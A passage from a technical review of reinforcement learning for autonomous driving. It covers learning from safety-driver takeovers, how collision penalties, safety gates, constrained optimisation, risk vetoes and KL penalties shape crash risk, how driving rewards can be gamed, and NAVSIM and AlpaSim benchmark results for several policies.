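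Such a recording shows the policy's mistake in the seconds before the takeover, then the driver's late correction. A policy that imitates the whole sequence can learn to react late. Direct imitation raised the policy's overall success rate in simulated tests from 70.9% to 75.3%, but lowered the rate on cut-ins from 86.9% to 84.9%.

Ren and colleagues therefore create alternatives to the recorded path. They shift the driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier and generate variations on the policy's own plans. A separate model, trained on normal driving and on the takeovers, scores the candidates. The best one replaces the recorded path only within the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores higher by a set margin. The recorded path was replaced in about a third of cases. After fine-tuning on the revised paths, the policy succeeded in 81.6% of all tests and 92.7% of the cut-ins.

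This is supervised learning, with no exploration. Improvement was measured in simulation, using 587 scenes rebuilt from other takeovers on real roads. The surrounding traffic in these scenes repeated its recorded movements.

Learning from takeovers requires filtering out the needless ones. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi, analysed 2,843 takeovers from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Its method works backwards from each takeover to find when another road user first moved in a way that was rare in the policy's training. If it finds no such moment, it treats the takeover as casual and discards it. One weakness is that it also discards takeovers in which the policy failed in a familiar situation. The team rebuilt representative cases in the CARLA simulator, including 100 versions of a cyclist or pedestrian rushing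 across the road, and trained the policy on them with reinforcement learning.

In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected cases where humans took over from autonomous buses on fixed urban routes. They replayed these cases in a simulator and kept the 756 in which the policy consistently failed. They then generated safe and unsafe variants of each case and trained the policy to tell them apart while imitating the human corrections. In simulated tests on past takeover scenes, this raised the average driving score from 44.6 to 69.7, while direct imitation reached 51.5. Most of the gain came from better progress and wider time margins. The collision component rose only from 94.6 to 96.5, so crash avoidance improved much less than the overall score suggests.

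### What supervised driving can teach

The cars and buses in these three fleet studies drove as well as their policies allowed, without exploring on the road, and the developers collected the failures. Kendall and colleagues' Twizy, by contrast, took deliberately random actions, which was acceptable at 10 km/h on a private road. Zhou and colleagues do both, collecting failures on public roads and exploring only in simulation.

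Supervised driving can teach a policy to keep its lane, follow a route and correct mistakes that develop slowly enough for a person to notice. It also reveals situations that engineers had not thought to simulate. In the fleet studies, these lessons came from takeovers, which can be very rare. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 km between takeovers for automated vehicles in the United States. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 525 million km to collect as many takeovers as Ren and colleagues used.

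The most severe events are even harder to learn from. If a pedestrian steps out half a second ahead of the car, the supervisor has no time to take over, and the event is likely to enter the data as a crash. Once a company removes the supervisor, as Waymo has in its driverless cars, nobody is at the wheel to take over.

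## How safety constraints enter the training objective

In simulation, no human driver takes over to mark a failure, so developers have to define failure in advance and decide how much it counts against progress and comfort. They can subtract a fixed penalty for each violation, multiply the reward by a safety gate, limit the expected number of violations, or train a separate risk model to rule out dangerous actions. Many also add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its pre-trained version.

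### A fixed penalty for each violation

The simplest design subtracts a cost whenever the car breaks a safety constraint:

R = Σ (r_t − w·c_t)

Here r_t is the ordinary reward at step t, mostly for progress. The cost c_t is 1 if the car breaks the constraint at that step and 0 otherwise, and w is the size of the penalty. NVIDIA's reward for the cut-in has this form, with w = 10 for a collision and w = 5 for leaving the road. *CRAFT* penalizes the policy for every step it spends in the opposite lane, off its route or in the emergency lane. It penalizes a collision only once, and more heavily if the car was going fast.

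The size of the penalty determines how much crash risk a trip is worth. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, work this out by comparing three drives: one in which the car arrives, one in which it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Driving and staying parked are worth the same when the crash probability q satisfies

G(parked) = (1 − q)·G(arrives) + q·G(crashes)

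where G is the total reward for a drive. A policy that crashes less often than this earns more by driving.

Knox and colleagues could apply the comparison to nine published rewards, one of them for a racing video game. Under seven, the drive that crashed halfway scored higher than the parked car. The other two scored the parked car higher, but even under the strictest of the nine, driving scored higher than staying parked for a policy that, by the study's rough estimate, crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

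Those rewards date from 2021 or earlier, but the same calculation applies to NVIDIA's. If progress counts as a fraction of the route, a parked car scores 0, an arrival scores 1 and a crash halfway scores 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. Parking scores higher than crashing, as it should. But the break-even crash rate q is 1/10.5, so driving still scores higher on average than parking if the car crashes on nearly one trip in ten. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 100,000 five-mile trips. For driving to outscore parking only at that crash rate or lower, the penalty would have to be about 100,000.

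A penalty that large is a problem early in training, because a policy that still crashes on 1% of its trips would lose about 1,000 points per trip on average and would score higher by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good policy, which pre-training provides, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

GRPO creates a different problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which grows along with the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough to dominate a group, raising it further no longer makes the policy more careful. In the earlier group of four runs, raising the penalty from 10 to 100,000 would leave the advantages practically the same.

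Penalties can work well when they correspond directly to something the policy can do. *MindDrive* (2025) trains a policy to choose among high-level actions such as stopping, and reports a marked improvement from adding a penalty for stop-sign violations. But each new penalty adds another weight to choose, and Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crisp-Drive* that hand-weighted rewards are sensitive to scaling. Their own policy has conservative, moderate and aggressive modes, which in effect give the same risk three different weights.

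### Safety gates and World Engine's reward

A safety gate multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it. At each step, *World Engine* uses

r = r_col × r_road × (5·r_prog + 5·r_ttc + 2·r_comf) / 12

- r_col is the collision gate. It is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 for a single collision with a static obstacle such as a parked car, and 0 for any collision with a moving road user.
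- r_road is 1 if every corner of the car stays within the drivable area, and 0 otherwise.
- r_prog is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a separate planner estimates the car could safely cover.
- r_ttc is 1 if the car is more than one second from a collision, assuming that everyone keeps their present speed, and 0 otherwise.
- r_comf is 1 if acceleration and steering stay within comfortable limits, and 0 otherwise.

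The formula closely follows the PDM Score, a common measure of driving quality. Some possible outcomes of a scene like the cut-in show how it works:

| Outcome | Gates | Progress | Time margin | Comfort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full progress at a safe distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Smooth braking, half the progress | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Standing still | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
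| Full progress, less than a second from the van | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Full progress, but hits a parked car | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Hits the van | 0 | any | 0 | any | 0 |

A car that stands still scores 7/12, or 0.583, because it earns full points for time margin and comfort. A car that makes full progress with an unsafe time margin gets the same score. *World Engine* reports that weighting progress and time margin equally helped to avoid policies that stop indefinitely and policies that accelerate through near misses.

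The scores are sensitive to the choice of weights. Another planner, Qwen-Drive, uses weights of 6 for progress, 4 for time margin and 2 for comfort, according to *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026). With those weights, standing still scores 0.50 and the near miss scores 0.67. These scores exclude the planner's additional reward for staying near the recorded path.

A policy that maximises expected reward can still take a large risk of crashing, even if a gate multiplies the reward by zero after a crash. Suppose the policy makes a single decision. It can stand still for a reward of 0.583, or attempt a manoeuvre that earns 1.0 if it succeeds and 0 if the car crashes. With crash probability q, the manoeuvre has an expected reward of 1 − q, which is higher than the reward for standing still whenever q is below 5/12, or 41.7%. If the only danger is hitting a parked car, which earns 0.29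 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 59%. The gate therefore sets the reward for a crash without limiting its probability, and how much risk the policy takes depends on the rewards for the alternatives.

Real training involves many decisions, and *World Engine* ends the episode as soon as the car breaks a hard constraint, so a crash also forfeits all later reward. For example, in a scene with eight decisions, the car might either go at once or wait one step and then proceed safely. Waiting gives 0.583 for the first step and 7 for the rest, a total of 7.583. Going at once gives 8 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it is the better choice only if the crash probability is below 5.2%. In a long drive with later rewards discounted by 1% per step, those rewards total about 99 points, and the threshold drops to roughly 0.4%.

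But termination lowers the threshold only when the car could still earn reward safely in later steps. The threshold returns to 41.7% at the last decision of the scene. It is also 41.7% if the only alternative is to stand still for all eight steps, since the comparison is then between 8 × (1 − q) and 8 × 0.583. If the simulation continues after the crash and the car can earn full reward again, it loses only one step's reward. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a score of roughly this kind in the HUGSIM benchmark, where a collision sets the score for that step to zero before the benchmark averages over the episode.

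When rewards are negative, ending the episode at a crash can encourage crashes. If a car is stuck off its route with 20 steps left and a penalty of 1 per step, a crash that ends the episode with a penalty of 10 gives a smaller total penalty than continuing.

Gates also discard information that the policy could learn from. A car that brakes hard and touches the van at walking pace scores 0, the same as one that hits it at full speed. If every run in a group ends in a collision like these, all the scores are 0 and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that optimising a hard-gated driving score directly can produce sparse learning signals and unstable training. *CRAFT*'s speed-dependent penalty would distinguish the two collisions.

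### A limit on expected cost

Developers can also state how many violations they will tolerate and let the training algorithm find the price. The usual framework is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a reward and a separate cost. Qu and colleagues write the problem as

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the policy's expected return, J_C is its expected total cost over an episode, and d is the limit on J_C. If a crash adds 1 to the cost and ends the episode, d = 0.01 means at most one crash per hundred episodes on average.

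To solve this, the algorithm moves the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier μ:

min over μ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_R(π) − μ·(J_C(π) − d)]

In practice it alternates between two updates, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. It first improves the policy with μ as the penalty per unit of cost. Then it adjusts the penalty:

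μ ← max(0, μ + η·(J_C − d))

where η is the step size. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls when the policy is under it.

Suppose the policy can drive cautiously, for a return of 0.6 and no crashes, or boldly, for a return of 1.0 and a crash in 5% of episodes. The crash limit is 1% and the step size η is 10. The penalty weight μ starts at 0, so the policy drives boldly, and each update raises μ by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4. After 20 updates μ reaches 8, where the two styles have the same penalized return, because 1.0 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.6. Above 8 the policy switches to cautious driving, the crash rate drops to zero, and μ falls by 0.1 per update until bold driving has the higher penalized return again. The best solution within the limit is to drive boldly in 20% of episodes, for an average return of 0.68 and a crash rate of exactly 1%.

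A developer could have fixed the penalty at 8 from the start only by knowing in advance how the policy's options would turn out. The limit d is easier to discuss because it is a number of crashes. The penalty rises only when the policy crashes more often than the limit allows, so the method suits a simulator much better than a public road.

The constraint guarantees a limit on the expected cost, which no choice of gate does by itself. If the algorithm solves the problem, the simulator is accurate and the cost counts the right events, the expected cost over the training scenes is at most d. With a cost of 1 per crash and no discounting, the probability of a crash in an episode is also at most d.

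The limit applies to an average over scenes. A crash rate of 1% overall could mean no crashes in nine-tenths of the scenes and a 10% crash rate in the remaining tenth, which could be all the scenes where another car cuts in. The average also depends on the mix of scenes, so meeting the limit on a collection of dangerous scenes is weak evidence about the crash rate per mile in ordinary traffic. If the algorithm discounts costs by 1% per step, a crash at step 90 counts as only 0.4 of a crash. And if every collision has a cost of 1, a scrape counts as much as a fatal crash.

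Averaging also affects learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* observes that a uniform penalty tends to make the policy too cautious in safe states while leaving it unsafe in hazardous ones. One remedy is to replace the single multiplier with a function of the state, so the penalty can be high just behind a van and low on an empty road. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one such method, feasible actor-critic. The algorithm must then learn the right penalty for every kind of situation, including those it has rarely seen.

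Low limits are particularly hard to enforce. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations, because the cost signal becomes sparse as violations become rarer. If a policy is exactly at a limit of one crash in 100,000 episodes, 99% of 1,000-episode batches will contain no crash. The multiplier falls after each of those batches, although the policy has not become safer, and then rises sharply after a single crash.

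An inaccurate simulator weakens the guarantee further, because the algorithm applies the crash limit only to simulated crashes. The earlier lemma on crash probabilities implies that a policy that never crashes in a simulator with an error of 0.01% per step could still crash in 0.9% of real 90-step episodes, so a stricter limit can't fully compensate. Having the algorithm learn its own simulator from data doesn't help either, since Qu and colleagues warn that imagined driving does not guarantee safety while the learned model is inaccurate.

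### A risk estimate that vetoes actions

The limit on expected cost shapes the policy during training, while a veto checks each decision the policy makes. A simple version, which *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* calls a safety layer, learns to predict an action's cost as a linear function and replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest one whose predicted cost does not exceed a threshold. Suppose the predicted cost in the cut-in is 0.3 + 0.1a, where a is the acceleration in m/s², and the threshold is 0.2. If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the layer changes that to braking at 1 m/s², the gentlest braking that meets the threshold.

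Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, use a veto that looks further ahead. They developed it at Nuro, a self-driving company. A model that has learned from human driving first proposes a set of possible paths. Two learned value functions then rate each path. Q_task estimates the future reward, mostly for progress, and Q_risk estimates the future cost, such as a collision. The policy may choose only from

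A_safe(s) = {a : Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε}

where ε is the risk threshold. If no path qualifies, a separate recovery policy takes over, whose only aim is to reduce risk.

In the cut-in, the estimated risks might be 0.60 for holding speed, 0.20 for swerving onto the hard shoulder, 0.03 for braking gently and 0.01 for braking hard. With a threshold of 0.05, only the two braking paths remain, and the task policy picks gentle braking because it makes more progress. If the car has reacted too late and every path is above 0.05, the recovery policy takes the one with the lowest risk, regardless of progress. Nuro's version can track several kinds of risk, and Booher and colleagues exclude a path if it exceeds the threshold for any of them.

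This veto is part of training, unlike a filter added to a finished policy. The policies gather experience with the veto active, and both value functions learn from the simulated results. Because collisions are rare and come late, the algorithm passes the collision signal back over several steps at a time. It also reduces the task value of risky paths so that the policy doesn't change abruptly at the threshold.

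Booher and colleagues tested the method in Waymax, a simulator that uses recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset. They compared it with the path-proposing model on its own, which always took its most probable path, and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| | Collisions | Departures from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.29% | 14.22% |
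| SAC | 18.03% | 24.73% |
| CIMRL | 16.76% | 21.65% |

CIMRL cut the collision rate by more than half, but the car left the road more often than with imitation alone. Booher and colleagues attribute the road departures to the path-proposing model, whose heading errors build up until its proposed goals lie off the road. Plain reinforcement learning achieved most of the reduction in collisions, so the table is weak evidence that the veto itself prevents them. The imitation baseline was also poor, straying an average of 30 metres from the recorded human path.

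In a second test, on 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own data, CIMRL had 18% fewer collisions than an imitation policy and got stuck 45% less often. When the team added paths from hand-written rules, the car got stuck 83% less often than with the imitation policy, but the reduction in collisions shrank to 12%. The paper presents these figures under the heading "real world", although they come from simulation with traffic that did not react to the car. Nuro has also driven on public roads with CIMRL in control, but it published only selected examples from those drives and no crash or intervention rates.

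The collision rate was nearly 17% with the veto active, so the threshold does not guarantee safety. Q_risk is an estimate learned in simulation, and the veto doesn't block dangers that the estimate misses. The veto can also fail when the car doesn't detect a danger. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, says that its path filter relies on the model's front-view perception. The filter can therefore miss vehicles approaching from behind and any objects that the model fails to detect.

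Even with a perfect estimate, the threshold would limit only the risk of each decision, not the risk of a whole trip. Suppose Q_risk estimates the chance of a crash in the next ten seconds and the threshold is 1%. A car that took a 1% risk in every ten-second period would have a 97% chance of crashing within an hour.

### What the KL penalty does to rare actions

The KL penalty serves a different purpose, which is to preserve the policy's good driving habits. *World Engine* maximises the total reward minus

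λ · Σ KL(π(·|o_t) ‖ π₀(·|o_t))

where π₀ is the pre-trained policy, o_t is what the car observes at step t, and λ is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones. It is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that the new policy takes.

For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the objective. This means that r(a) − λ·log(π(a)/π₀(a)) must be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

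π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose that in the cut-in, braking earns a reward of 0.79, as in the table of *World Engine*'s reward, and continuing earns 0 because the car hits the van. The pre-trained policy brakes 10% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the odds of braking rise by a factor of exp(0.79/0.2), or about 52, which raises the probability of braking to 85%. With λ = 1, the factor is only 2.2 and the probability rises to 20%. If the pre-trained policy brakes just 0.1% of the time, the probability reaches only 5% even with λ = 0.2.

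So a penalty that corrects a moderately bad habit can leave a very bad one almost unchanged. Even in the best of these cases, the car drives into the van 15% of the time. To reduce that to 0.1%, λ would have to be about 0.09 for the policy that starts at 10% and about 0.06 for the one that starts at 0.1%. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the reward.

Later rewards help here, as they do with gates. If braking preserves a reward of 0.79 at each of eight steps, and the later steps incur no KL penalty, the total is 6.3. With λ = 1, the policy that started at 0.1% would then brake 36% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the single decision. Perfect optimisation would reach these probabilities, but in practice the policy must sample braking before it can learn from it. At 0.1% per attempt, a group of eight attempts will include braking less than 1% of the time.

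Values of λ can't be compared directly between systems, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the reward. *AXE* uses a λ of 0.02 with PPO. It also freezes the 48.3 million parameters of the pre-trained policy and trains only about half a million additional parameters in the planner and a value function. The planner chooses from 8,192 paths taken from recorded driving, so it can't make a manoeuvre outside that set, such as a tight U-turn, however high the reward.

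Training should protect a policy's existing abilities, because correcting its failures can make it unsafe in scenes it used to handle safely. Guan and Li compared their selective correction with conventional reinforcement learning on 1,708 simulated urban scenes, of which the original policy handled 1,464 safely. They trained with both methods on scenes where the original policy had failed. Conventional training repaired 45.5% of the unsafe scenes but kept only 59.5% of the safe ones safe, so the total number of unsafe scenes rose from 244 to about 726. Selective correction repaired slightly more of the unsafe scenes and kept 99.1% of the safe ones safe.

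*MindDrive*, unlike that comparison, tests a KL penalty, comparing it with a term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. With the KL penalty, the driving score was 2.33 points higher and the success rate 5.85 percentage points higher. The result supports staying near the pre-trained policy in general, but it doesn't show whether the penalty also discouraged rare emergency manoeuvres.

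### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

All of these methods depend on someone defining the right rewards and costs. In reward hacking, a learner finds an unintended way to earn reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds, exploiting a flawed scoring rule and exploiting a fault in the simulated environment, and driving rewards are open to both.

Excessive caution results from a flaw in the scoring rule. *World Engine*'s reward gives 0.583 for standing still, and one training method in that study produced a policy that avoided failure in 87% of dangerous test scenes but made little progress. HUGSIM multiplies its total score by the fraction of the route completed, so a car that never moves scores zero. If this score were used as a training reward, however, even a manoeuvre with a 99% chance of a crash would have a higher expected reward than standing still, so the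 policy would learn to attempt it when nothing better was available.

Counting only at-fault collisions can encourage unsafe braking. *World Engine* counts a collision as the car's fault if the car hits a stationary object or hits anyone with its front, and also counts some side collisions. If the car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, the collision gate stays at 1, so the crash doesn't cut the reward to zero, though the policy can still lose some reward for comfort or time margin. This exemption makes sense when the simulated traffic only repeats its recorded movements, but it gives the policy little reason to learn to look behind before braking, which it will need to do on a real road.

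With a threshold, a policy can learn to leave only just enough room to meet it. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a gap of 5.1 metres gives a time margin of 1.02 seconds and earns the full score, the same as a gap of 50 metres. Because progress earns more reward and extra distance does not, the best policy in the simulator may follow at barely more than a second from a collision. If the simulator places the van 20 centimetres too far away, the real margin is 0.98 seconds, which is below the threshold. The rule also assumes constant speeds, so a pedestrian standing at the kerb and about to step out doesn't affect the score.

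NAVSIM-v2, a newer version of the benchmark behind the PDM Score, contains further examples. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), a policy loses no points for driving up to two metres in the wrong direction, and only half the score for driving up to six. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that the benchmark also sets a term to 1 in any scene where the human driver scored 0 on it. This is reasonable if the human had to cross a line to pass a broken-down lorry, but a policy that swings much further into oncoming traffic than the human did also loses no points on that term.

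Some rewards leave out something that passengers or other drivers care about. *AXE* scores paths on collisions, drivable area, progress and similarity to human driving, but not on comfort, and acknowledges that this omission can make the driving less smooth than a human's. Other rewards include hints about how to drive. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers and found that 13 clearly did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the lane centre or penalising lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

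There is a mathematically safe way to give such hints. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, adding a term of the form

F = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged. Here φ is any score for states, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor. Let φ be the distance to the car in front and γ be 1. Dropping back from 10 metres to 20 earns 10 points, and closing up again costs 10, so the policy gains nothing by repeating the cycle. If the reward paid for dropping back and charged nothing for closing up, the policy could collect 10 points every time. The formula protects the original reward from the hint but does nothing to correct a mistake in the original reward.

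Developers usually find such mistakes by watching what the policy does. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. This catches obvious loopholes, but it can fit the reward to one algorithm and one set of scenes. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that researchers still test only a few handmade reward variants and merge several aims into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes using human preferences between behaviours to correct a hand-written reward instead of replacing it.

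Errors in a reward are hardest to notice when the same formula is also used for evaluation. *World Engine* trains with a reward closely related to the PDM Score, and evaluates with the PDM Score itself and a simpler count of scenes without a failure. A policy that has learned to stay 1.02 seconds from a collision passes the time-margin check in both the reward and the PDM Score.

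## Studies that score planned trajectories against recorded traffic

NAVSIM, the benchmark behind the PDM Score, lets developers score a planned path without driving it. The policy receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A program then calculates what would have happened if the car had followed that path while everyone else moved as they did in the recording.

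Developers can also use these scores as rewards. The policy proposes several paths for the same moment, the program scores each one, and training makes the better ones more probable. In the cut-in, the proposals might be to brake, to hold speed and to swerve onto the hard shoulder. The van makes its recorded movement in all three cases, and the program checks whether the two vehicles would overlap. The policy receives camera input only once, so developers don't have to render new images. Of the ways to train a camera-based policy on rewards, this one therefore needs the least computation.

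### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the benchmark as a compromise between closed-loop simulators and older tests that mainly measure the distance from the human driver's path. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), it has about 103,000 training moments and 12,000 test moments, all from real driving in which a car could not simply continue its past motion. In the simulation, according to *BLUE* (2026), a controller steers a simple model of the car along the planned path in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other road users move as they did in the recording.

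The PDM Score has the same gates and terms as *World Engine*'s reward, and studies usually multiply it by 100. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists reference scores of 94.8 for human drivers, 89.1 for a rule-based planner that knows the exact positions of other road users, and 65.6 for a small network that receives only the car's own state.

A one-point rise in the average score can mean that 1% of the scenes went from a crash to a perfect drive, or that the car made 2.4 percentage points more progress in every scene. The averages of the separate terms show more clearly what changed, but *S2Planner* (2026) warns against recalculating the overall score from them, because NAVSIM combines the terms within each scene before averaging.

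NAVSIM is an open-loop test because the policy never receives a second input, though some studies call it closed-loop since it simulates the car's motion.

### Collision penalties and preference pairs

The simplest reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this reward in *WorldRFT* to fine-tune a camera-based policy. The policy normally outputs a single path, but GRPO needs several to compare, so they sampled others from a bell-shaped distribution centred on that path. A KL penalty kept the policy near its pre-trained version.

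The study's abstract reports 83% fewer collisions on nuScenes, an older collection of recorded scenes, but this figure compares the policy with another team's model. Reinforcement learning itself reduced the policy's average collision rate from 0.15% to 0.05%. Over the full three seconds of the plan, the rate fell from 0.23% to 0.16%, a difference of about four frames in a validation set of about 6,000. On NAVSIM, the score rose from 87.0 to 87.8.

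Shang and colleagues use the scorer to teach the policy which human-like paths are dangerous. Their policy chooses from 8,192 paths that summarise recorded human driving. In the first stage of training, the target probability of each path is proportional to

Sim(a)^0.1 × PDMS(a)

where Sim measures how close path a is to the human's, and PDMS is its PDM Score on a scale from 0 to 1. The small exponent gives safety far more influence than similarity. A path with a tenth of the similarity has a target only 21% lower, while a path that hits the van has a target close to zero however human it looks.

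The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model training that learns from pairs of outputs. For each scene, the algorithm samples 1,024 paths from the policy. It prefers the one with the best combination of similarity and safety. It rejects the one closest to the human's path among those with a PDM Score below 0.3. In the cut-in, this could be a path that brakes almost as the human did, but slightly too late. The loss is

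L = −log σ(β·[log(π(a_w)/π_ref(a_w)) − log(π(a_l)/π_ref(a_l))])

Here a_w is the preferred path, a_l is the rejected one, π_ref is a reference version of the policy, β is 0.1, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy makes the preferred path more probable than the reference does, or the rejected path less probable. The formula takes into account which path scored higher, but not by how much.

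DPO raised the score from 88.8 to 90.0. When Shang and colleagues instead rejected the path with the worst combined score, DPO reached only 89.3, so more than half of the gain came from rejecting dangerous paths that resemble the human's. The first stage made a larger difference. A version that learned only from human similarity scored 82.5, and adding the PDM Score to its targets raised this to 88.8 before any preference training. A version that learned only from the PDM Score reached 87.2 but had more collisions, which supports keeping some imitation in the objective.

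Dangerous paths that resemble the human driver's are easy to find. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched about 16,000 paths for ones that are on average 0.3 to 1 metre from the human's but score zero under NAVSIM-v2's rules. They found at least one for 85.8% of their training samples. Not all of these paths end in a collision, because leaving the road also sets the score to zero.

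Shang and colleagues also used their method to train a policy on data from Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark that Gao, Liu and colleagues used for TakeVLA. The policy completed 30.6% of the routes in time without a violation, compared with 30.0% for the best of four older methods. Shang and colleagues give no result for the policy before DPO, so we can't tell from this test whether training on the preference pairs improved closed-loop driving.

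### A bonus for unfamiliar paths

A policy that samples paths close to its own habits may never find a better manoeuvre. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, therefore add a bonus for unfamiliar paths. Their model plans a path and also predicts the camera and depth images that the car would record along it. It learned to predict images from human driving, so its predictions are less certain for paths unlike those humans took. The bonus b grows with this uncertainty, and the reward is

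R = PDMS + λ·b if PDMS > δ, and R = PDMS otherwise

where λ sets the size of the bonus and δ is a safety threshold. The best threshold was 0.9. To exceed it, a path must pass both gates, keep the required time margin and, if it is also comfortable, make at least 76% of the reference planner's progress. A novel way of crashing therefore earns no bonus.

The bonus contributed little. The policy scored 88.50 before reinforcement learning, 90.19 with the PDM Score as the only reward, and 90.36 with the bonus added. Sheng and colleagues' headline score of 93.7 comes from generating six paths per scene and keeping the best. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) does the same for some of its results, using the PDM Score to select the path. A car on the road couldn't choose this way, because computing the score requires knowing where everyone will be for the next four seconds.

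The bonus also favours changes of direction over changes of speed. In 1,000 scenes of straight driving, Sheng and colleagues altered either the speed or the direction of the human's path. The speed changes moved the car 5.8 metres from the human's path on average but received a bonus of only 0.04, while the direction changes moved it 2.2 metres and received 0.29. Sheng and colleagues see this as correct, because driving the same route at another speed is hardly a new behaviour. In the cut-in, however, the policy needs to discover a change of speed, which the bonus would do little to encourage.

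### Qwen-Drive-1.0 in open and closed loop

*Qwen-Drive-1.0*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, also includes a closed-loop test before and after reinforcement learning. The policy builds on a general vision-language model. During reinforcement learning, the team kept that model fixed and trained the part that plans the path.

All of the reinforcement learning was open loop. For each recorded scene, the policy produced eight plans, and the algorithm compared their rewards as GRPO does. The random variations bend or stretch the whole path smoothly, so the plans differ as manoeuvres and not just by jitter. The scenes came from three sources:

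- For 15,000 NAVSIM scenes, the reward was the PDM Score plus a term for staying near the human's path, in which each metre of average distance cost 0.2 points on the score's 0-to-1 scale.
- For 15,000 scenes from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, it was closeness to the human's path alone.
- For 479 difficult scenes from Waymo's public data, it combined that closeness with ratings that people had given to several possible paths.

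The NAVSIM score rose from 88.2 to 90.7. The separate terms show a pattern that the other studies share:

| | PDM Score | Collision term | Road term | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldRFT* | 87.0 → 87.8 | 97.5 → 97.8 | 96.0 → 96.8 | 80.9 → 81.7 |
| *DriveDPO* | 88.8 → 90.0 | 97.9 → 98.5 | 97.3 → 98.1 | 84.0 → 84.3 |
| *ExploreVLA* | 88.5 → 90.4 | 98.7 → 98.8 | 96.3 → 97.9 | 82.3 → 83.5 |
| *Qwen-Drive-1.0* | 88.2 → 90.7 | 98.4 → 98.6 | 96.6 → 98.2 | 82.4 → 84.8 |

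In every study, the road term improved more than the collision term, which was already close to 100 and so had less room to rise. Even so, the policies mainly learned to plan paths that stay on the road.

The team then tested the policy in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, which renders new camera images as the car departs from the recorded path. The test covered 916 scenarios:

| | Before | After |
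|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 24% | 12% |
| At-fault close encounters | 12% | 11% |
| All close encounters | 38% | 41% |
| Progress | 54% | 48% |
| At-fault score | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| All-event score | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The car left the road in half as many scenarios, a difference far too large to be due to chance. AlpaSim counts close encounters as well as collisions, and these hardly changed. With 916 scenarios in each test, chance could produce a difference of about three percentage points in at-fault encounters and more than four in all encounters, so neither change is clear evidence of an effect.

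The at-fault score is the average distance driven between at-fault events. Road departures and at-fault encounters together fell from 36 to 23 per 100 scenarios, while progress fell by a ninth. These changes multiply the score by about 1.4, which matches its rise from 0.27 to 0.37. Nearly all of the rise comes from fewer road departures. The score doesn't improve when it also includes encounters that other road users caused.

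Progress rose from 82.4 to 84.8 on NAVSIM but fell from 54% to 48% in AlpaSim, which the Qwen team describes as a shift towards safer but more conservative driving. Driving less can itself raise the at-fault score. Another model in the comparison, DriveWAM, scored 0.53 while often standing still and making only 35% progress, but it had close encounters of some kind in 56% of scenarios.

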